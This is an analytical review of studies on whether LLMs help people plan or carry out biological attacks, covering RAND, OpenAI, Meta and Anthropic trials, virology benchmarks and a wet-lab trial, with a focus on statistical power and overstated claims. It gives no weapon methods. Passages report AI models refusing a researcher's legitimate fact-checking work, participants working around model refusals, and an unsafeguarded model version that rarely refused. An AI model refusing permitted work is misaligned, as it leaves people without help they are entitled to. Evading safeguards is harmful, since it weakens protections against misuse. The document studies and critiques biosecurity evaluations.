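Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether the team had an LLM. This is plausible, but it is also a problem for the experiment, because one unusual team can shift the average of a small group of teams. One of the four internet-only teams spent the first page of its plan disputing its scenario and scored the lowest of the four.

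### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* on 31 January 2024. For the study, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and half had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, which covered stages from choosing an agent to releasing it. Each task concerned a different agent so that nobody would learn how to carry out a whole attack. Specialists from Gryphon Scientific graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model.

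Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, though OpenAI cautioned that these gains might only reflect the long answers LLMs tend to write. On almost every task, more people with GPT-4 than without it reached 8 out of 10, OpenAI's chosen threshold for concern. The model did not save time or make the tasks feel easier. None of the differences was statistically significant by OpenAI's test.

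The figures seem to show that experts gain more from an LLM than students do, but the two groups used different models. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its refusals. The students' smaller gain could therefore be due to the safeguards as easily as to their lack of expertise, or it could be due to chance.

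Whether the experts' gain was significant depends on how many comparisons OpenAI made. Five measures, five tasks and two groups allow 50 comparisons, and two or three would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance alone. OpenAI therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of 50 results would have to pass a 0.1% test. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy, because no correction would have been needed. According to Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, this correction was the critics' main objection to the study.

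Both analyses are defensible. The correction guards against false alarms, and a researcher who singles out total accuracy after seeing the results may be picking a favourable test. But accuracy was the obvious thing to measure, and OpenAI wrote that in this field a missed danger may be much worse than a false alarm. OpenAI's interpretation was that GPT-4 without refusals may have helped experts find and set out dangerous information. That seems about right, though the study leaves open how large any help was.

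OpenAI also learned that such information was easier to find online than it had expected. Since attacks are still rare, it thought that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to be holding attackers back.

### Meta's unpublished numbers

Meta described a third study in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024). Pairs of participants had six hours to plan a biological or chemical attack. Some pairs had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control pairs used only the internet. The rest also had Llama 3, with web search, a library of hundreds of scientific papers and tools for running code. OpenAI had given its participants GPT-4 without any tools. Experts scored the plans. Meta reported no significant uplift and judged the risk of releasing the model to be low.

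Meta wrote that a preliminary study had shown its sample was large enough, but it did not publish the number of pairs or their scores, so outsiders cannot tell how large an effect the main study might have missed. Meta also did not mention removing the model's refusals. This omission matters more for Llama 3 than for GPT-4 because Llama 3 is an open model.

### How large an effect could they have missed?

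A null result is a finding of no statistically significant difference. It is more reassuring when the study has more power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Power depends on the number of participants and on how much their scores vary. Researchers measure that variation with the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the average.

If two groups have *n* people each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations, which is about how far the observed difference typically falls from the true one. The observed difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For four out of five studies to reach significance, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that. The smallest difference that a study can detect with 80% power is therefore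 about 2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations.

With 25 people per group, as in OpenAI's study, the smallest effect a study can reliably detect is 2.8 × √(2/25), or about 0.8 standard deviations. An effect that large would mean the average person with the LLM outscored nearly four-fifths of the people without it. OpenAI's correction for multiple comparisons raised this threshold to around 1.1 standard deviations if it covered 50 comparisons. Even without the correction, if the accuracy scores had a standard deviation of, say, 1.5 points, the study could reliably detect only a gain of 1.2 points or more, which is larger than the 0.88-point gain observed among the experts.

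The RAND study's main comparison was between eight plans and four. Peppin and colleagues give the sample size as 45, but each team of three produced one score, so the relevant sample size is the number of plans. With groups of eight and four, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect was 2.8 × √(1/8 + 1/4), or about 1.7 standard deviations. The scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so this difference was about 1.5 points on the study's nine-point scale.

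| Groups compared | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 8 plans and 4 plans (RAND) | 1.7 standard deviations |
| 10 people and 10 people | 1.25 |
| 25 people and 25 people (OpenAI, for each level of expertise) | 0.8 |
| 63 people and 63 people | 0.5 |
| 392 people and 392 people | 0.2 |

Mouton and colleagues acknowledged this limit, but their figures are optimistic. They wrote that their sample could have detected a difference of about 1.0 point. That is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have counted as significant, and if the true effect were that size, about half of all such experiments would miss it. They also wrote that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. Because precision grows with the square root of the sample size, ten times as many teams would lower the detectable difference only from 1.0 to about 0.3,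 and reaching 0.22 would take closer to twenty times as many.

RAND's experiment could still rule out a large improvement. Its scores were consistent with a true effect anywhere from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better (the 95% confidence interval). An LLM would have had to add about 3.5 points, far outside that range, to make the average plan satisfactory. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the chatbots of summer 2023, with their safeguards on, did not turn poor plans into workable ones for teams like these. Twelve scores are too few to show whether the chatbots improved the average plan by half a point, and nobody knew how much danger half a point would represent. OpenAI raised the same difficulty about its own scale.

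*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends equivalence tests, in which researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter and claim safety only if their data exclude an effect of that size. RAND's scores would support a claim that LLMs added less than one point, but not that they added less than half a point. The paper also recommends 95% power, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. OpenAI would have needed about 104 people in each group to detect an effect of half a standard deviation with that much power.

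After trying out their own laboratory protocol on volunteers, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that seeking statistical power, which would take bigger trials, "does not make sense for uplift studies", and that researchers should describe in detail how people use AI and where they go wrong. Such description is useful. Without RAND's chat logs and interviews, nobody would know how much the refusals had hampered its teams. But description cannot support the claim that a model adds no risk, which companies want to make when they release one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of this kind, more modestly asks developers to state what their experiment does and does not have the power to show.

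Small trials remain common. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the AI company Reflection had ten novices make plans with its model Beam and ten with an existing model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The trial could hardly have distinguished the two models with so few people and a task that almost everyone failed, and Reflection sensibly treated it as only one piece of evidence.

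### From "did not measurably change" to "do not increase"

RAND stated its findings more strongly in its summaries and publicity than in the study's conclusions. In the conclusions, Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". In the abstract, they wrote that existing LLMs "did not measurably change the operational risk of such an attack". RAND kept "measurably" in its website summary but dropped it from its newsletter, where it wrote that the results suggested that "today's LLMs do not increase the operational risk" of an attack by a non-state actor, and that LLMs were "not capable" of helping to plan one. In the press release, as Walsh quotes it, RAND stated flatly that LLMs "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" by such an actor.

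The change of wording matters because "did not measurably change" describes the outcome of an experiment, so a reader can ask how sensitive the measurement was. "Do not increase" is a general claim about the world, and twelve plans are far too few to establish it. Even the abstract slightly overstates the result, because RAND scored written plans, and the risk of an attack also depends on laboratory work that no team attempted.

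Mouton and colleagues shared the blame with the press office. They stated in the report's key findings that planning a biological attack lay beyond the "capability frontier" of LLMs, when they could have said that their teams had gained no detectable advantage.

OpenAI was more careful, but it too overstated its result when it wrote that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy". "At most" sets an upper limit, and a study that can detect only very large effects cannot show that the limit is low. Walsh added that the participants had only looked for information and had not created any threat.

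### Did the experts reverse themselves?

In April 2024, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave an optimistic reading of the evidence in *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, calling the change from 2023 an "about-face" by the scientific, academic and technology communities. ITIF argued that experts had warned of disaster, studied the risk more closely, and concluded that LLMs did not significantly help attackers. It cited RAND, OpenAI and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a body set up by Congress, which had reached a similar view in January. ITIF urged legislators to be wary of regulating early, arguing that a ban on open models would have stifled innovation without addressing the core biosecurity concerns.

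ITIF was right about the ban, which had too little evidence behind it in 2023 and no more after these studies. ITIF also reasonably preferred biosecurity rules that apply whether or not an attacker uses AI. Its claim of a reversal is much weaker. RAND, its main example, reported in October 2023 that LLMs gave some troubling answers, but called whether these added to the threat an "open question." RAND had not yet published a comparison of teams with and without an LLM. In January it answered that question and did not retract an earlier finding.

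ITIF offered no evidence that most of the other people it quoted from 2023 had changed their minds. It compared warnings from one group with conclusions from another. Some of the warnings also concerned dangers that the studies had not tested. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had told the Senate that models without safeguards might fill in the missing steps within two to three years, and an experiment on 2023 models cannot refute that. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for rules on models that could help create novel biological agents, which OpenAI's study did not test. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful, and that later models might be useful.

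RAND itself has since published the opposite conclusion about newer models. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that flawed safety assessments have created a false sense of security. Their paper relies on case studies rather than a new trial, so it does not overturn the 2024 result, but it does show that a result about one generation of models settles little about the next.

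Walsh had been more cautious in March, when he thought that neither study was conclusive and that both were most useful as guides to better research. He pointed out that the same differences in score could have been statistically significant with many more participants. He also worried that the scores hid how close participants came to succeeding and why they failed. Under OpenAI's marking scheme, someone who missed an early step got no credit for later steps they had worked out correctly, though this is realistic, because an attacker who fails early never reaches the later steps. RAND's teams could have received the same score after failing for quite different reasons.

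Walsh was wrong to object that OpenAI had used a single scenario, since each of its five tasks involved a different agent. But he was right on the main point. The studies gave good reason to doubt that the chatbots of 2023 helped attackers a great deal, but not to conclude that they didn't help at all.

### The review of December 2024

By the end of the year, Peppin and colleagues had reviewed four studies of LLMs: the MIT classroom exercise, RAND's experiment, OpenAI's, and a short report by Anthropic on its model Claude 3. Anthropic had found "minor uplift" compared with the internet, but had not given the number of participants or fully described its methods. The review did not include Meta's study in the comparison. Peppin and colleagues concluded that popular concerns about AI and biological risk were "not supported by the available scientific evidence".

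This was a fair description of the published experiments. None had shown that AI gave a statistically significant gain over the internet, and the MIT exercise, which seemed the most alarming, had not compared the two. Several of the reviewers worked for Cohere and Mistral, AI developers with an interest in how governments regulate models, but their argument relies on public documents that anyone can check.

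Peppin and colleagues went further in places than the evidence allowed. They wrote that the evidence suggested access to current LLMs "does not meaningfully increase" the risk that someone could plan and conduct an attack. Small studies that find no effect cannot show this, and they had noted the small samples themselves. They also described all the comparisons with the internet as non-significant increases, although RAND's teams had done slightly worse with LLMs.

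Some of their criticisms are now out of date. They knew of few experiments on whether LLMs help people troubleshoot laboratory work or do computational biology without technical training. Researchers have since run trials in real laboratories, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biological coding tasks as well as written questions. The verdict on "current" models is the most outdated, because it relied mostly on experiments with models from 2023. When the review appeared in a conference's proceedings in June 2025, they had added OpenAI's finding that deep research, a newer system, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but they still called the danger "a future risk rather than an immediate threat".

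Peppin and colleagues' complaint about secrecy still holds. Gupta and colleagues report that the STREAM standard's developers found no company report on a model that met all of its criteria. Peppin and colleagues' warning that three of the four studies relied on the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, also still holds, since a flaw in its approach could have affected all three. Their most important objection for policy was that, as of 2024, they knew of no experiment linking an LLM's help with information to success at any later step toward releasing a pathogen. The later study by Gupta and colleagues did not test that link, since it too scored plans on paper.

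## What did written and computer-based tests show from 2025 on?

In April 2025, four months after Peppin and colleagues published their review, the biosecurity research group SecureBio released results from a test that was hard even for specialists. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists on questions in the virologists' own fields. Later studies found that LLMs helped novices answer such questions and helped trained biologists write better plans. None of these studies involved laboratory work.

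### A test of practical knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, consists of questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that the questions often combine text with images and depend on tacit knowledge. The test's developers tried to write questions whose answers nobody could find online. A written test can only cover tacit knowledge that an expert can put into words, so it leaves out manual skill.

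Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer is marked correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. A random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being correct with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the experts averaged 22% when they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except LLMs and colleagues.

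That low score understates what virologists know, because a question counts as correct only if they judge every statement in it correctly. If every question had six equally hard statements, someone who judged 78% of the statements correctly would get only about 22% of the questions right (0.78⁶ ≈ 0.22). By September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached 58%, which on the same assumption means judging about 91% of the statements correctly. The model is clearly ahead, but the strict marking makes its lead look larger than it is.

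The result was still stronger evidence than anything from 2023. The experts had search engines but scored lower than o3, so the model was supplying answers that specialists could not find quickly online. This weakened the objection critics had raised in 2023 that chatbots might only repeat what a search engine would find. But no novices took the test, and nobody tried the suggested fixes in a laboratory.

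### Novices with several chatbots

In February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues published *LLM Novice Uplift*, which examined whether a novice could get this knowledge from a model. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and LLMs. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, typically did one longer coding or design task each, with or without LLMs. The LLM users could consult several models, including o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

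| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with LLMs | Experts without LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Biological coding task | 17% | 78% | – |
| Long-form virology design | 58% | 53% | – |

Novices with LLMs did better than those without on seven of the eight sets of tests. They also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Zhang and colleagues estimate that LLMs multiplied novices' overall odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They describe this as a gain in accuracy, but accuracy rose by less. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 4 to 19, or an accuracy of about 18%. Novices with LLMs were therefore right about three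 and a half times as often as those without, but still wrong more than 80% of the time.

The gain is too large to dismiss, but all the written answers came from the group of ten. Most of those ten were hourly on-site staff. Some participants in the study had tested language models or written prompts for them, and may have been better at questioning a chatbot than most beginners.

The long-form virology task, the only one on which LLMs did not help, was an expert-level design problem. Every participant received the published paper that described the relevant method, while the LLMs had to find suitable literature themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants therefore needed to read rather than search for information. If they are right, an LLM adds little for someone who already has the right paper. However, the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions, so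 this result is less reliable than the others.

Novices were also poor judges of their own answers. When they said they were completely certain, participants with LLMs scored about 45% on average, compared with 35% for those without. On most tests the best LLM working alone scored higher than novices using LLMs, and Zhang and colleagues think that participants may have trusted the models too little. Trusting a model blindly is riskier in a laboratory than in an exam, because acting on a wrong answer uses up time and materials, and somebody has to notice the mistake.

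Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with LLMs did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and they conclude that such safeguards hardly reduce misuse. This conclusion goes too far. The figure comes from what participants wrote, and those who didn't mention refusals may not have encountered any, because a question about a failed experiment looks much more innocent than a request for a weapon.

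Safeguards have also become stricter since then. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), a data scientist at the University of Virginia with a background in biodefence, describes trying to use a team of AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model refused at some point, and Turner eventually did the checking by hand.

### The companies' own trials

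AI companies can run trials that outsiders usually cannot, because they have versions of their models without safeguards. To test Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. Each group had eight to ten people, according to *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned about AI risk. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

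Zhang and colleagues call the gain "notable" and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stronger safeguards. But a trial this small can reliably detect only a very large gain, and it gives only a rough estimate of the gain's size. The Future of Life Institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it compared, although OpenAI and Meta had run trials on earlier models.

Anthropic later tested trained biologists as well. In a trial of Claude Opus 4.5, people with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a written virus-reconstruction task with the model as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial of 33 biologists with doctorates, those with Claude Mythos Preview earned 64% of the available marks and those with only the internet earned 37%, a statistically significant difference. Graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

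The trial is good evidence that a model improves experts' plans, but it shows very little about how many attacks would succeed as a result. A plan with a fatal mistake fails whether it earns 37% of the marks or 64%, so the model may have added nothing to the chance of a successful attack. But a better plan may need fewer corrections, and a biologist could make some of those without help.

Some of Anthropic's newer exercises cannot measure uplift. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes an exercise that paired five biologists with LLM specialists and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease, and three had a general microbiologist. Graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that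 the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

That is plausible, but every team had the model. Without an unaided generalist team for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the expertise gap the model closed and how much the generalists would have closed by reading. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model, but they may have misjudged what they could have done alone.

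### When a company can't rule out the danger

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic had set one for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4, it applied the protections for that threshold, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), including measures to stop the model from helping with such weapons.

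Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" and did not announce that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Anthropic later explained that better results on its tests meant it could no longer confidently rule out the model's ability to help people with basic scientific training.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. It applied the safeguards for its "High" level of biological ability as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

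Both decisions depended on tests that are better at showing safety than danger. A model that cannot answer basic virology questions probably cannot guide a novice through the work, but one that answers them all may or may not be able to. As a company's models improve, it therefore loses its evidence of safety before it has any proof of danger. Ho and Berg likewise find low benchmark scores reassuring and high scores "highly ambiguous".

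A company can reasonably act at that stage, because blocking some biology questions inconveniences researchers and loses the company some business, while failing to block a dangerous one could kill many people. Ho and Berg looked at all this evidence and thought Anthropic "largely justified", although they did not think the evidence strongly supported the claim that LLMs could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. The commercial cost also makes the decision a little more convincing than a warning to a Senate committee, since companies have an incentive to play down their models' dangers and avoid restrictions.

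Anthropic's language has become stronger since then, though not consistently. The company wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". This is a claim about marginal risk, and it is much stronger than saying that a risk can't be ruled out. In the summary of its September system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached "CB-1", a threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The body of the card was less firm than the summary, as in RAND's 2024 report. There, Anthropic wrote that this was "difficult to say with full confidence" and that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold.

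### Results for the newest models

By late 2026, Anthropic was treating its strongest models as past the threshold for helping to make known weapons, but it was still unclear whether they could also help make new ones. A model reaches this higher threshold, which Anthropic calls "CB-2", if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists otherwise needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, released earlier in 2026, fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

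Mythos 5.1 did well on computer-based biology tests. In one, models and people received measurements for a set of RNA sequences without being told what the molecules did. They had to predict the measurements for other sequences and design better sequences. Mythos 5.1's predictions scored above the 90th percentile of 57 specialists, and its designs scored above the 75th. Anthropic considers this skill necessary but not sufficient for designing dangerous sequences.

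The biologists who probed the model were less impressed. They gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. None rated it as equal to a world-leading expert. It made order-of-magnitude errors and presented guesses as figures, and its answers left out obstacles until users challenged it. Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. This makes the model less useful to novice attackers, who need more help than experts but are less able to check it.

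Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same model, but Fable has strict biological safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise with viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, so the newer model was evidently saving more time. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which means graders did not expect the plans to work.

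OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. SecureBio had tested it before release, including a version without biological safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model remained highly capable but did not show a "distinct step change" from earlier models. In one test, an early version without the outer layer of safeguards rarely refused requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

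### Objections to the tests

Ho and Berg argued in June 2025 that the tests were becoming too easy for models. Of the three public benchmarks that companies used most, only the Virology Capabilities Test still left models much room to improve. The other two were also less realistic. In part of one, researchers planted errors in published protocols and asked models to find them, but an attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg compared questions in the other to a science quiz.

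The virology test may now have a similar problem, even though no model is close to a perfect score. On the updated version of the test, Anthropic reported scores of 0.55 for Claude Opus 5, 0.59 for Mythos 5 and 0.58 for Mythos 5.1. On the older version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 0.56. Changing the software reversed the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5, so the test can no longer show which of these models is better at virology.

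Another objection is that developers disclosed too little about their tests. For the Opus 4 trial, Anthropic said that a fivefold gain over the internet group would indicate "significant additional risk", and gave that group's baseline as 25%. Ho and Berg pointed out that five times 25% is 125%. If the maximum score was 100%, no result could have reached the threshold. Anthropic did not publish the range of scores, though doing so would not have helped an attacker. Ho and Berg also found no published biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

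The thresholds themselves are also hard to check. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives rough figures for the expected harm implied by companies' thresholds for cyberattacks, but none for biology, where the evidence is too thin. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but doubted that Anthropic's method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. He also wanted to know what score would have changed Anthropic's mind. Unless a company says what score would do so, outsiders cannot tell whether it is applying a rule or making a fresh judgement each time.

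Ho and Berg's most important criticism is that the tests leave out physical obstacles. An attacker needs manual skill and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive to build and hard to acquire unnoticed. Someone with a written plan for getting a laboratory still has to get one. But they thought sceptics might exaggerate the problem of manual skill, since virologists do not treat it as clearly more important than the other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. Turner's review, more than a year later, was still mostly about the gap between test results and an estimate of real-world risk.

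The developers accept much of this. In the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic wrote that it was "not sure" how gains on a test translate to the real world, and that it had funded longer studies of laboratory skill. By September 2026, it was calling its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" and relying on expert judgement as well. It also planned to drop a test of whether models could design DNA that avoids sellers' checks, because it doubted that a high score meant the designs would work. Anthropic defends its caution mainly by arguing that short tests can also understate the danger, since they may miss general improvements that make a researcher more productive over months.

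OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which a model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments, so it cannot have seen the answers in its training data. In another, the model runs a simulated laboratory workflow using harmless organisms. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. These are better tests of whether a model understands experiments, but they don't involve a person trying to carry one out.

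Outside testing could partly make up for what companies keep secret, because a group like SecureBio can examine a model without publishing everything it finds. SecureBio had 18 days between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, enough time to run benchmarks but not to train novices and watch them work.

### A partial vindication

The tests show that the 2023 concern about knowledge was justified. Amodei told senators that year that models' help with the missing steps was still unreliable. By 2025, models were outscoring virologists on practical questions that the virologists could not quickly answer with a search engine, and novices could get some of that knowledge from the models. The claim that LLMs offer nothing beyond the internet already overstated the results of the 2024 experiments, and it is now wrong for written work.

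The tests do not show that AI would enable untrained people to carry out biological attacks, because a written test cannot measure whether a model helps with laboratory work. Novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gained far less than the test scores might suggest. People with doctorates have shown the clearest gains in planning, but they needed less help to begin with and are better able to spot a model's mistakes.

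The companies' threshold decisions are not separate confirmation of the risk either. Anthropic and OpenAI acted in 2025 largely because they could no longer rule out danger using their tests, and the link between those same tests and real attacks is disputed. That uncertainty justified stronger safeguards, but the decisions were precautions, so governments can't rely on them as proof of danger.

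## Did AI help novices in a real laboratory?

The non-profit Active Site ran a trial from June to August 2025 to find out whether the AI models that were outscoring virologists on written tests could also help beginners in a laboratory. It is the largest public trial of its kind, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Beginners with AI completed the full set of core tasks no more often than beginners with only the internet, although they did a little better on most of the individual tasks.

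### Eight weeks without a teacher

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so refusals like those that hampered RAND's teams in 2023 are unlikely to explain the result.

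Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers gave participants safety training and four hours of training in using LLMs, but no other training. Each task came with a goal but no protocol, so participants had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could read online forums but not post on them, and they could not ask anyone for help.

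The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a virus that does not cause disease. The other two were a pipetting warm-up and measuring RNA.

Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, and the scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended but before they knew who was in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, paid for part of the work and advised on the design but did not control it.

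### Small gains on single tasks

| Task | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |

The top row is the main measure, and it comes down to five people in one group and four in the other.

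The clearest gain was in cell culture, though it fell just short of significance (P = 0.059). The test was one-sided, so it could detect only an advantage to the LLM group. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gain was significant (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). But that comparison leaves out everyone who gave up or missed too many sessions, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks. LLM users also succeeded about six days sooner on average, so the models probably did help with this task.

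Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model after seeing the results. The model estimated that LLMs would multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, it estimated a multiplier of 1.32, even though fewer novices had completed them with LLMs than without. This estimate was above 1 because the model also used the better results on the other tasks. That is reasonable if LLMs help about equally with every task, but they may not have helped with cloning at all.

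The researchers also broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are not independent, because someone who never starts a task fails every step of it, so a modest lead at the beginning can reappear at each later step. Still, for each of the four tasks they analysed in this way, Hong and colleagues estimated a probability of between 81% and 96% that LLMs helped people progress.

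They concluded that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures but "were associated with a modest performance benefit". That summary is fair if readers take "modest" as a best guess, since the uncertainty range includes no benefit and some harm.

### What the trial could detect

Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to complete the core tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters and experts to predict the result, and most of them also expected a larger effect than the trial found. The tasks were much harder than the pilot tests had suggested, which left the trial with little statistical power.

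For two groups of *n* people with true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the difference is √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*). As with the planning studies of 2024, a trial has 80% power when the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors. If *p*₁ is 6.6% and each group has 76 people, *p*₂ has to be about 22% for the trial to have that power. The standard error is then 5.5 percentage points, and the gap between the two rates is about 15 points, or 2.8 standard errors.

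The trial could therefore have reliably detected a gain only if LLMs had more than tripled the success rate. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised it to about 17%. A trial with 80% power to detect a doubling of the success rate would need roughly 320 people in each group.

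The 95% confidence interval for the LLMs' effect on the completion rate runs from a decrease of 10 percentage points to an increase of 7. This is good evidence that the models did not raise completion to 20% or more, but it is consistent with a rise from 6.6% to 13%. Most novices would still fail at that rate, but twice as many would succeed, and if the same held for real attackers, the expected harm from them would double.

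### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson and colleagues had run a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

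The difference could easily be luck. If four of the ten volunteers were going to finish whichever group they were in, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Specialists also helped volunteers who got stuck, which makes it harder to tell how much the AI helped.

The pilot's observations are more useful than its score. While preparing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features, and it kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. o1 did not have this problem, but some volunteers said its long answers slowed them down.

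### Why were the gains so much smaller than on paper?

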